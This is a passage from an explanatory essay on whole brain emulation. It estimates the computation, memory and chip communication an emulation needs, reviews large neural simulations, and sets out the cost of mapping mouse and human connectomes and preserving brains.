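To show that emulation will never happen, someone would have to find a barrier that better tools can't remove. The brain might depend on a process that affects behaviour and that no computer can calculate, or it might lack scale separation, as turbulence does. Rose's point about hormones and Edelman's point about variable signals don't establish either barrier. Some philosophers argue that an emulation couldn't be conscious, but even if they are right, it might still behave like the original.

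Even if generic emulation works, copying a particular person could be impossible if memories depend on something that disappears before the brain is preserved, such as a pattern of electrical activity that stops at death. To settle this, researchers would have to find out what physically stores a memory and whether preserved tissue still contains it.

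## How much computation an emulation needs

Nobody can give a single figure for the computing power an emulation needs, because nobody knows which physical details store a memory. In a roadmap published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom instead estimated the computing power needed at each level of detail. Their estimates for a human brain range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is close to Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

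### The cost of each level of detail

For most levels, the estimate is the number of things the model tracks, times the operations needed to update each one, times the number of updates per second.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | average activity of 100 million groups of neurons | 50 terabytes | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking network | each neuron's spikes and each synapse's strength | 8 petabytes | 10¹⁸ |
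| 5. Electrophysiology | voltage and ion channels in 10¹⁵ compartments | 10 petabytes | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | also about 100 small molecules in each compartment | 1 exabyte | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | also about 1,000 proteins in each compartment | 10 exabytes | 10²⁶ |
| 8. Protein states | also which of ten states the proteins are in | 100 exabytes | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Protein locations | also where in the compartment the proteins are | 1 zettabyte | 10³⁰ |
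| 10. Single molecules | position and velocity of 10²⁵ molecules | 310,000 zettabytes | 10⁴³ |

A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, an exabyte a thousand petabytes, and a zettabyte a thousand exabytes. The roadmap has no computing figures for its two coarsest levels or for a quantum model.

A population model averages over about a thousand neurons at a time, so it can't represent what any one of them does. A spiking network models each neuron individually, with a separate strength for each synapse. But it treats the neuron as a single point, so an input has the same effect wherever on the cell it arrives. In a real neuron, two inputs that arrive close together on one branch may have more effect than two that arrive far apart.

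Level 5 captures this by dividing the neuron into compartments short enough that the voltage varies by only about 5 percent within each. On a long, unbranched fibre, a compartment can be a tenth of a millimetre or more. On the heavily branched dendrites, where most inputs arrive, it has to be a hundredth of a millimetre or less. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore assume 10,000 compartments per neuron, about one per synapse.

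Level 6 adds chemicals such as calcium, which help control how synapses change. A model that includes them might learn because its molecules behave like the brain's, whereas the makers of a simpler model have to write a learning rule. The next levels add the proteins that carry out these changes, their states (including the phosphorylation patterns mentioned earlier) and their positions. At level 10 the model follows individual molecules, which move so fast that it needs 10¹⁵ updates a second instead of 10,000 or a million.

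That last level is out of reach. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simulations of individual atoms usually cover a few billionths of a second or less, and at most a few millionths even on special hardware. An ion channel can take milliseconds to open. The researchers think such simulations will be useful mainly for setting the numbers in simpler models.

Sandberg and Bostrom call their estimates "quite debatable", and some of their arithmetic is inconsistent. At level 4 they list 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹, not the 10¹⁸ they give. An appendix also puts the memory needed for a detailed electrical model at 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, a figure that Zanichelli and colleagues repeat as the top of the roadmap's range. But the inputs listed beside it, 10¹⁵ compartments at 14 bytes each, give only 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, so the published figure looks like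 a mistake.

These errors matter less than the choice of level. Level 6 needs ten million times as much computation as level 4, and most participants in the Oxford workshop chose a level from 4 to 6.

### Counting neurons and synapses

All these figures come from the mechanistic method, which is easiest to follow for a network of simple spiking neurons.

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the equations that describe it. The leaky integrate-and-fire model, the simplest in common use, treats the neuron as a single point whose voltage slowly leaks away between inputs. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, first developed for a squid's giant nerve fibre, calculates the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane. Eugene Izhikevich, a computational neuroscientist, designed a model of intermediate complexity that uses two equations to imitate many patterns of firing without representing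 the ion channels behind them. The table uses his 2004 estimates, as reported in the roadmap. The last column multiplies them by 86 billion neurons and 1,000 milliseconds.

| Neuron model | Features of real firing it can reproduce | Operations per millisecond | Human brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 3 | 5 | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich | 21 | 13 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 19 | 1,200 | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ |

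Izhikevich was rating his own model, which Zanichelli and colleagues say can need hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond for each neuron when accuracy matters. For the leaky integrate-and-fire model, they give 4 to 40. At that rate, simulating 86 billion neurons would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

This leaves out the synapses. Suppose there are 1.6 × 10¹⁴ of them, roughly Tang's count for the neocortex, and that updating one takes a single operation. A program that updates every synapse every millisecond then does 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and each neuron fires once a second, it does 1.6 × 10¹⁴, a thousand times fewer. With the neurons included, the total is between 5 × 10¹⁴ and 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and most of that range depends on whether the program updates synapses when no spike has arrived.

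Programmers call the first approach time-driven and the second event-driven. The event-driven approach works for simple synapses because nothing unpredictable happens to them between spikes. If a synapse's effect fades at a known rate, the program can record when the last spike arrived and, when the next one arrives, calculate how much the effect has faded.

Estimates of how much computation event-driven programs save differ because the sources define "time-driven" differently. Sandberg and Bostrom write that time-driven and event-driven programs are about equally fast, while Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven programs to need a few orders of magnitude less computing. Sandberg and Bostrom's time-driven program updates every neuron at each step but handles a synapse only when a spike reaches it. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, 10,000 synapses per neuron and one spike a second, each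 neuron gets 10,000 updates and receives 10,000 spikes a second, so skipping the neuron updates saves little. The time-driven program that Zanichelli and colleagues describe also updates every synapse at every step, which event-driven programs avoid.

Event-driven methods help less if many neurons fire at once, since the program has to keep a queue of spikes in order. They also work poorly for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, because the voltages of these neurons change continuously.

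### Two scenarios for a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate in detail how much computation two models need. The simpler model has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and falls smoothly after each spike. The other divides each neuron into five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments and gives the synapses short-term plasticity, so that heavy use temporarily weakens or strengthens them. Neither model has long-term plasticity, so neither could form a new memory. Both models also leave out hormones, other slow chemical signals and non-neuronal cells.

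They conclude that one modern graphics processor is fast enough for a worm or a fly in either scenario, a mouse would probably need a small cluster, and a human brain would need a very large one. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online essay written with help from an AI model, gives their figure for a human brain in the five-compartment scenario as 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 98 percent of it for synapses.

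This figure is plausible. It allows eight or nine operations per update if 1.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses are each updated every 0.1 milliseconds. The other 2 percent of the computation allows each neuron about 3 million operations a second, within the 0.3 to 4 million that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a mouse neuron. Schons, who led work on the report, also puts a human-scale model at about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in his essay for Asimov Press. He describes its neurons as the simplest possible, but the type of neuron hardly affects the total if synapses account for nearly all the computation.

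Published figures can differ a lot depending on whether they include synapses. For emulating a mouse brain, the 2025 report in one place gives around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, while Schons's essay gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵. The lower figure is about what one gets by multiplying a mouse's 70 million neurons by the FLOP/s needed to simulate each neuron without its synapses.

The five-compartment scenario needs about one seven-hundredth of the computing that Sandberg and Bostrom estimate for level 5. Both estimates use detailed electrical models, but Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10,000 compartments per neuron instead of five. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Carlsmith as saying that two to five are often enough to capture how a neuron's branches affect its firing, though they add that highly detailed models could need hundreds. Existing supercomputers come close to the required speed if five compartments are enough,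 but fall short by a factor of thousands if 10,000 are needed.

None of these figures includes the computation needed to fit a model, that is, to adjust its settings until it matches recordings from real neurons. Fitting can take many runs of the model, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the computation required varies too much to estimate.

Simulating the body and surroundings adds little to the computation an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a body with some 600 muscles, and several times that for a virtual world convincing to all the senses. Early emulations could manage with a simpler world, like that of a video game. But if Moravec's 10¹⁴ were enough for the brain, a convincing world would take more computation than the brain.

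### Computing enough to match human abilities

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith asks how much computing would be enough to do any mental task that a human brain can do. This is different from asking what it takes to copy a brain, because the machine could work quite differently inside as long as it did the tasks equally well.

He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He compares the problem to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough, even though the steel bridge isn't equivalent to any particular number of bricks.

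Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and used four methods, of which he relies most on the mechanistic method. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes a second per neuron, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also allows each of 10¹¹ neurons between 100 and a million operations a second to decide when to fire, which gives the same range.

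He expects learning to fit within this range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow and don't need constant updating. He also doubts that other signals, such as hormones or local electric fields, would add much, since they tend to be slower, less precise or less common than spikes. Slow processes take little computation if a few numbers describe them, but a model that had to follow a thousand proteins at every synapse would quickly exceed his range.

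The functional method gives less consistent answers. Carlsmith scales up from the retina by factors of 1,000 to a million, depending on whether he compares neurons, synapses, mass, volume or energy. Starting from Moravec's estimate of 10⁹ calculations a second for the retina, he gets 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. But artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and scaling those up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. He treats the higher figures as weak evidence that his main range is too low. The evidence is weak because nobody designed those networks to use as little computing as possible.

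Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2 can classify ten images a second with about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He guesses that matching a person at this would take a hundred times as much computation, and that the task uses 1 percent of the visual cortex, which has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. This works out at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls the guesses "very made-up", so the agreement with his central estimate is only weak support for it.

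Carlsmith's third method uses physics to estimate an upper limit on the computation needed. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This gives a limit on FLOP/s only if the brain erases at least one bit for every operation a computer would need to do the same job. That seems likely, because cells use far more energy than the minimum, but it isn't a law of physics.

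His remaining method, which he discusses only briefly, measures communication. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a supercomputer benchmark, traversed edges per second, which counts the links a machine can follow each second in a huge network. AI Impacts treats each spike crossing a synapse as following one link. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain follows between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links a second. The best supercomputer of November 2014 managed 2.3 × 10¹³, just above the bottom of that range.

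This estimate uses the same product of synapses and firing rate as Carlsmith's mechanistic method, so the two aren't separate evidence about how active the brain is, although AI Impacts presents its estimate as fairly independent of those based on computation. Using the benchmark avoids having to decide how many operations a spike is worth, but its networks average 32 links per node, while AI Impacts puts the brain's figure in the thousands.

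Some estimates are much higher. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) used a deep neural network to imitate the behaviour of one neuron, and Carlsmith says that a whole brain of such networks might take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. That allows 10¹⁰ operations a second per neuron, more than 8,000 times as many as a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron without branches needs. Other ways of imitating a neuron may need less computation. The roadmap also lists an estimate of 10²⁸, which treats the protein tubes that stiffen a cell as memory that switches every nanosecond. Carlsmith finds the arguments for figures below his range more convincing than those for figures above it.

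Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, like Moravec's 10¹⁴, is an estimate of the computation needed to do the tasks a brain can do, not to copy a person. A model could do all of those tasks well and still leave out whatever makes one person more anxious than another.

### Memory and communication

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought processing speed would be harder to achieve than memory. Since then, processing speed has grown much faster than the speed at which chips move data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak processing speed has tripled, while the speed of reading from memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of communication between chips by a factor of 1.4. Over ten years, this makes processing about 240 times as fast, reading from memory about 10 times as fast and communication between chips about 5 times as fast.

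Memory size has also grown more slowly than processing speed. Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004 and ran at 41 trillion operations a second. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, has 540 times the memory and about 42,000 times the speed.

Fetching data from memory slows brain models more than many programs, because they do so little arithmetic with each piece of data. The roadmap allows 8 bytes per synapse, half for where it connects and half for its current state, which comes to 1.3 petabytes for 1.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses. A program that updates them all every 0.1 milliseconds has to read 1.3 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second, or about one byte for every operation in the five-compartment scenario. Processors can do many operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so they spend most of their time waiting for data.

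An event-driven program reads far less, but it still has to keep every synapse in memory in case a spike arrives, so memory capacity can determine how many chips it needs. Nvidia's H100 does 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit operations a second. Its advertised speed for AI is about thirty times as high, but that relies on circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says brain models can't use. A time-driven human model at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need about 200,000 H100s. The essay estimates that event-driven methods and shorter numbers would cut the requirement to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even with long-term plasticity added. On speed alone, 15,000 chips would then be enough.

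But the essay also estimates that the synapses would take up 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing them would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips. The essay estimates 10,000 to 40,000 chips, so that figure must rely on compressing the data. Schons, who allows 1 to 3 petabytes, says a human model would need about 20,000 graphics processors and would still run slowly. Storing his range would take 3,500 to 10,500 of the newer chips with 288 gigabytes.

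Communication between chips is harder to fix by buying more of them, because more spikes then have to travel between chips. Each connection in a brain has its own fibre, but a neuron simulated on one chip may have targets on hundreds of others, and all the messages share the same cables. Programmers reduce the traffic by sending only the time and origin of each spike, bundling spikes into a single message and keeping closely connected cells on the same chip. The last method suits real brains fairly well if most connections are short, but spikes on long connections still have to travel between chips.

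Some engineers build chips specially for spiking networks, with memory next to the circuits that use it. Intel's Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, can run 1.15 billion neurons with 128 billion synapses. About 75 such machines would have enough neurons for a human brain, but matching the number of synapses Tang counted in the neocortex would take almost 1,300.

### The largest simulations

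In 2005, the year of Kurzweil's forecasts, Izhikevich simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, 100 billion, with 10¹⁵ synapses, on 27 ordinary processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. The machine had far too little memory to store that many connections, so the program recalculated each one whenever it needed it. This works for invented wiring that follows a formula, but an emulation has to store the wiring of a real brain.

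In 2006, a team used an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer to run a much smaller but more detailed model of the cortex, with 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses. Each neuron had six compartments, and the synapses had short-term plasticity, so the model is a good check on the five-compartment scenario in the 2025 report. The computer could do 11.5 trillion operations a second and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity. It therefore had the capacity to do about 6 million operations per synapse for each simulated second, compared with fewer than 100,000 in the 2025 estimate. At the 2006 rate, a human brain would need about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

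Better programs and chips have probably narrowed this gap. But the 2025 figure counts only the arithmetic in the equations, and a real run also spends time moving data and waiting for it. Zanichelli and colleagues give the same warning about their estimates.

Schons considers the Fudan University run, described earlier, the closest anyone has come to a human brain model. It simulated about five minutes of activity, which would take ten hours at its slowest speed. He attributes the slowness mainly to communication between the graphics processors rather than their speed. The team had made the job easier by giving each neuron about 600 synapses on average, which he says is five to ten times too few. More synapses would require more memory and more messages between processors that were already waiting for one another.

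In 2025, researchers used Japan's Fugaku supercomputer to run a model of the mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. That is about 2,600 synapses per neuron, over four times as many as in the Fudan model, but the mouse model has only about one nine-thousandth as many neurons. Fugaku can do about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If computing needs grew in proportion to the number of neurons, a model with as many neurons as a human brain would need more than 3 × 10²¹ operations a second, although human and mouse neurons differ and the run may not have used all of Fugaku's capacity.

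These runs show that a large enough cluster can hold and update a network with as many neurons as a human brain, and that moving data is what slows it down. They provide almost no evidence about accuracy, because the computation a run needs depends on how many neurons and synapses it has and how often they fire, not on whether the connections are right. If the Fudan team had shuffled its wiring at random while keeping the same activity and traffic between chips, the program would have run at about the same speed.

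To find out how much detail matters, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building the most detailed model possible, then removing details until its behaviour changes. Small animals are the obvious place to start. If the computation needed for their level 5 is proportional to the number of neurons, emulating a fruit fly would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or some 200 H100 chips running at full speed. A well-funded laboratory could afford that now, but it would still lack the data to fit the model.

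## Whether a human brain can be scanned

Much of the data missing from brain models would have to come from scans. Every complete map of an animal's synapses so far has come from dead tissue that was preserved, cut up and imaged. Researchers have made such maps for worms and flies, and have partly mapped pieces of mouse and human brain, each about a cubic millimetre. A whole human brain has more than a million times the volume of one of those pieces.

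### From tissue to wiring diagram

The thinnest nerve fibres are less than 100 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and lie packed against one another. To follow them and find their synapses, a scan needs a resolution of roughly 10 to 20 nanometres. The standard method has five steps:

1. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals that bond its proteins together, stain the cell membranes with heavy metals and set everything in resin.
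2. A machine cuts the block into slices a few tens of nanometres thick.
3. An electron microscope photographs each slice. Ordinary light microscopes can't separate details closer than about 250 nanometres.
4. Software lines up the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses.
5. People proofread the tracing, joining pieces of a neuron that the software left separate and splitting neurons that it wrongly merged.

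The tracing has to be extremely accurate. A fibre that runs ten centimetres through 30-nanometre slices crosses more than 3 million of them, so one mistake per million slices would break the trace about three times. Wrongly merging two neurons can be worse, because it may give one of them thousands of the other's synapses.

Some laboratories shave the tissue instead of slicing it. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes how a team mapped a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which together are the size of a poppy seed. They cut the tissue into 66 pieces, then repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a layer about a ten-thousandth as thick as a human hair. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year. The process destroyed the tissue, so nobody could rescan it for details the images had missed.

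### Scanning a living brain

An electron microscope can't scan a living brain, because its beam works in a vacuum and passes only through very thin samples. X-rays go deeper, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that used them to resolve individual synapses at better than 40 nanometres. But the experimenters had to freeze the sample and embed it in a resin that withstands radiation.

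Light does less harm, but brain tissue scatters it. Standard fluorescence microscopes can image 200 to 300 micrometres into the brain (a micrometre is 1,000 nanometres). Two-photon microscopes, which use infrared light, reach 600 to 800 micrometres, and three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres, but a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Even near the surface, these microscopes cannot resolve details smaller than half a micrometre, which is 25 to 50 times too coarse. The brain also moves with every heartbeat and breath, which blurs fine detail.

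Kurzweil's nanobots, the blood-cell-sized robots that he wanted to send through the capillaries, would largely solve the problem of depth, because no part of the cortex is more than a few hundredths of a millimetre from a capillary. But the robots would still have to image synapses through the tissue in between, where light, electrons and X-rays have the same drawbacks as they do outside the skull. The robots couldn't easily leave the capillaries to get closer, because a blood cell is about 8 micrometres across and the gaps between brain cells are mostly less than a tenth of a micrometre.

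Getting the data out of the brain would be another problem. Raw images of a human brain at this resolution come to about 10²¹ bytes, so sending them over a year would take about 250 trillion bits a second. At a trillionth of a joule per bit, which would be very efficient for a wireless link through tissue, the transmitters would use 250 watts. That is more than ten times the brain's own power use, and the heat would probably kill the tissue. If the robots traced the neurons themselves, they could send just a list of connections, but each would need a powerful computer inside it.

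Nobody has built such a robot, and Kurzweil's projected date of around 2030 is only about four years away. The closest idea Zanichelli and colleagues discuss is neural dust, tiny wireless sensors scattered through the brain. They consider it a speculative way to record activity throughout a mouse brain, but it wouldn't map synapses.

### What people have mapped so far

The table takes its sizes from Zanichelli and colleagues' web edition and its descriptions of progress from their full text. MICrONS is an American project on the mouse visual cortex. H01 is a slab of human temporal lobe, 170 micrometres thick, that surgeons removed while treating a patient for epilepsy.

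| Brain or sample | Volume (mm³) | Neurons | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 0.002 | about 300 | about ten complete connectomes |
| Adult fruit fly, brain | 0.04 | about 140,000 | proofread for a female and a male |
| Larval zebrafish, brain | 0.08 | about 100,000 | imaged several times, proofreading under way |
| Mouse cortex (MICrONS) | 1 | about 120,000 | over 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
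| Human cortex (H01) | about 1 | about 16,000 cells | 104 cells proofread at release |

People had proofread the axons, or output fibres, of about 1.4 percent of the neurons in the mouse sample. Software found 523 million synapses in the sample, but proofreaders had verified only about 500,000 connections, or about one for every thousand synapses. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the project's main paper, counts 1,046,656 proofreading corrections by September 2024. The corrections are spread unevenly because researchers mostly fixed the cells that their own studies needed.

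The human sample was less complete. The 104 proofread cells were 0.65 percent of those the software had identified, and expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, proofreading 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

Mapping has become much cheaper, though. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. That is a 165-fold fall since 1986, or a halving about every five years, which is far slower than the yearly doubling that Kurzweil claimed for brain-scanning resolution and data. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish larva's.

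### The price of a mouse connectome

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain by electron microscopy. According to Schons's summary in Asimov Press, imaging would take twenty microscopes about five years and cost $200 to $300 million, proofreading would cost another $7 to $21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adds about $800 million for aligning and tracing the images by computer. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years, which implies a cost of $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year.

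Schons now thinks the job could take about five years and cost $100 million. The Wellcome total is 80 to 220 times that amount. He bases this estimate on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and a Google program called PATHFINDER.

Expansion microscopy makes it possible to use light microscopes, which are cheaper than electron microscopes. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer gel, anchor its molecules to the gel and add water, which makes it all swell evenly. If the tissue expands 16-fold in each direction, a microscope that resolves 250 nanometres can separate details that were about 16 nanometres apart. Researchers can also label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't show.

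A team using a version of expansion microscopy called LICONN reconstructed densely packed neurons in mouse cortex, with a resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took them 6.5 hours. Another expansion microscopy system, ExA-SPIM, has imaged entire mouse brains in 24 hours per colour channel, but its resolution is 250 nanometres at best, which is far too coarse to trace every neuron.

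The barcodes come from E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation. In its method, PRISM, viruses carry genes for 18 proteins into a living mouse's brain. Each neuron takes up a random selection of these genes and fills with the corresponding proteins, which researchers later stain and image. Payne calculates that 18 proteins, each present or absent, give 2¹⁸ or 262,144 combinations. On average, about 270 of a mouse's 70 million neurons would share each combination, but close neighbours rarely would. If a fibre disappears at a damaged spot and one with the same barcode appears on the other side, software can join them.

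Zanichelli and colleagues report that barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as conventional single-colour labelling and let software match fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. The test covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. The team expanded the tissue only fivefold, which gives a resolution of about 50 nanometres. To follow the thinnest fibres, they would also need a method like LICONN.

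PATHFINDER divides the images into neuron fragments, proposes ways to join them and judges whether the resulting shapes look like real neurons. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* reports that PATHFINDER reduced errors in tracing mouse axons about tenfold, as measured on a sample of cortex. An extrapolation to a whole mouse brain suggests that proofreading would be as much as 84 times faster than earlier estimates.

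Dividing Wellcome's 100,000 person-years by 84 leaves about 1,200 person-years, but other published figures suggest more work would remain. Schons says PATHFINDER can proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If he means an hour of a human proofreader's time, a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, Google, 2026) reports that training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neurons reduced its errors by 4.4 percent, which would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the number of errors, the total is 157 ÷ 0.044, or about 3,600 person-years.

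At $70,000 to $210,000 a year, 3,600 person-years of proofreading would cost $250 to $750 million, well above Schons's $100 million estimate for the entire project. His estimate therefore depends on barcodes or better software removing most of the remaining work. If the eightfold gain from barcodes came on top of PATHFINDER's, proofreading would cost about $30 to $95 million. But the two methods probably correct many of the same errors, and PATHFINDER was tested on electron-microscope images, not expanded tissue. His estimate is possible, but it assumes that three methods will work together on a brain about 50,000 times larger than the sample used to test barcodes and 500,000 times larger than LICONN's.

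### Mouse projects in 2026

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet. In April 2026 Januszewski and Rieger called reconstructing entire mammalian brains "far out of reach" and said proofreading was still the most time-consuming step. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025), published several months after PATHFINDER, also describes proofreading as the bottleneck.

The largest current projects aim to scan about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 percent of a mouse brain. They belong to a $150 million programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023. A Harvard-led team that includes Google has a budget of $33 million to work on the hippocampus. Changes in the agency's priorities seem to have affected the team's funding in early 2025, but Zanichelli and colleagues say the technical work appears to be continuing without the agency's support. The Allen Institute leads another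 project, which will use two 91-beam electron microscopes for five years to scan a loop of connections between the cortex and deeper regions.

Payne predicted in December 2024 that a mouse connectome could be completed within five years. E11 Bio plans to increase both the imaged volume and the number of barcodes about tenfold each year. Starting from a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, it would need to reach a full cubic millimetre by the end of 2026 to stay on schedule.

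More money is going into spreading the technology. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. Bock now wants to use the method across biology. The project may help the field grow, but $19 million is less than a fifth of even Schons's price for a mouse.

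### From a mouse to a person

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the volume of a mouse brain at about 500 cubic millimetres and that of a human brain at about 1.2 million, 2,400 times as large. The table scales up the imaging time accordingly, assuming that microscopes run without stopping and scan everything once. The last row is for a microscope that nobody has built, with LICONN's resolution and ExA-SPIM's speed of 946 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, about 56 times LICONN's.

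| Method | Volume per microscope per year | Microscope-years for a mouse | Microscope-years for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy (Wellcome) | 5 mm³ | 100 | 240,000 |
| LICONN as tested | 1.3 mm³ | 370 | 890,000 |
| LICONN at ExA-SPIM's speed | 75 mm³ | 7 | 16,000 |

At the fastest rate, 3,200 microscopes could scan a human brain in five years. An ExA-SPIM system costs $175,000 to $250,000, so the equipment would cost $560 million to $800 million if the sharper version cost no more. Reading barcodes or labelling many proteins would require scanning the same tissue several times, which would multiply the time. For electron microscopes, scaling up Wellcome's imaging budget gives a cost of $480 billion to $720 billion.

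The volume of tissue would also be a practical problem. Expanding a human brain 16-fold in each direction would increase its volume about 4,000 times, from 1.2 litres to nearly 5,000 litres. Workers would have to cut the brain into many small blocks, process them without losing any, and match the fibres across every cut.

A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels measuring 10 nanometres on a side, so a human brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹. At one byte per voxel, the images take up 1.2 zettabytes, which matches the figure in the web edition of the 2025 report. The report's full text gives about twice as much because it assumes two bytes per voxel. At the roadmap's 8 bytes per synapse, the list of connections would be about a million times smaller than the images.

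Payne says storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, which scales to $2.4 trillion for a human brain. A project would therefore have to compress the images as they arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues report a method that shrinks electron-microscope images by up to 128 times without harming the tracing of neurons. At that maximum, the data for a human brain would shrink to about 9 exabytes, which is still enormous.

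Proofreading would remain the largest cost unless software improves a great deal. If a mouse brain takes 3,600 person-years with PATHFINDER, a human brain would take about 9 million, which would cost at least $600 billion. Schons's estimate of $100 billion for the first human connectome is a little over $1 per neuron, about the same as he expects for a mouse. Scaling his mouse estimate by number of neurons gives $123 billion, but scaling it by brain volume gives $240 billion. Volume seems the better guide, since microscopes have to image all the tissue between the cell bodies.

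Scanning a whole human brain at lower resolution looks much more feasible. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten X-ray facilities in Asia and the Pacific, aims to map one at 0.3 micrometres. It has reached a speed of a cubic millimetre a minute, and at that rate a whole brain would take a little over two years. The map would show where cells are and where long fibres run, but not individual synapses. A map at 10 nanometres would have 27,000 times as many voxels.

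### Preserving a person's brain

A scan can only record what survives until someone fixes the tissue. When the heart stops, brain cells run out of oxygen, swell and begin to break down. Small blood vessels also become blocked, which keeps fixative from reaching parts of the brain. The H01 sample avoided most of this damage because it came from a living patient, so its quality is a poor guide to the condition of a brain hours after death.

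Large brains can be preserved well under good conditions. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit, awarded a prize for preserving a whole pig brain. The winning method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, pumps fixative and then a high concentration of antifreeze through the blood vessels. Technicians can then cool the brain to about −135°C without ice crystals forming and tearing the cells. Electron microscope images of samples from the pig's brain showed well-preserved membranes and synapses.

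But the pig was under anaesthesia when the pumping began, and the procedure killed it. Doing the same to a person would mean ending their life, or at least having a team ready to start as soon as they died. The judges also looked only at samples. Finding out whether fibres can be traced throughout a preserved brain would require scanning and reconstructing far more of it, because one badly damaged patch could break every fibre that crosses it.

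Protein barcodes could help bridge such patches, but not in people who are already dead, because only living neurons can make the proteins. A future patient would need engineered viruses throughout their brain before death. Strong fixation can also keep tissue from swelling evenly and antibodies from reaching its proteins, so a brain preserved for electron microscopy may be unsuitable for the cheaper expansion method.

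## Whether wiring is enough to reproduce brain activity

Even with a perfect scan of a brain, the builders of an emulation would still have to work out how the living brain behaves. People have tried this longest with the worm *C. elegans*, and researchers still do not agree on an emulation of it.

### Four decades with the worm's wiring

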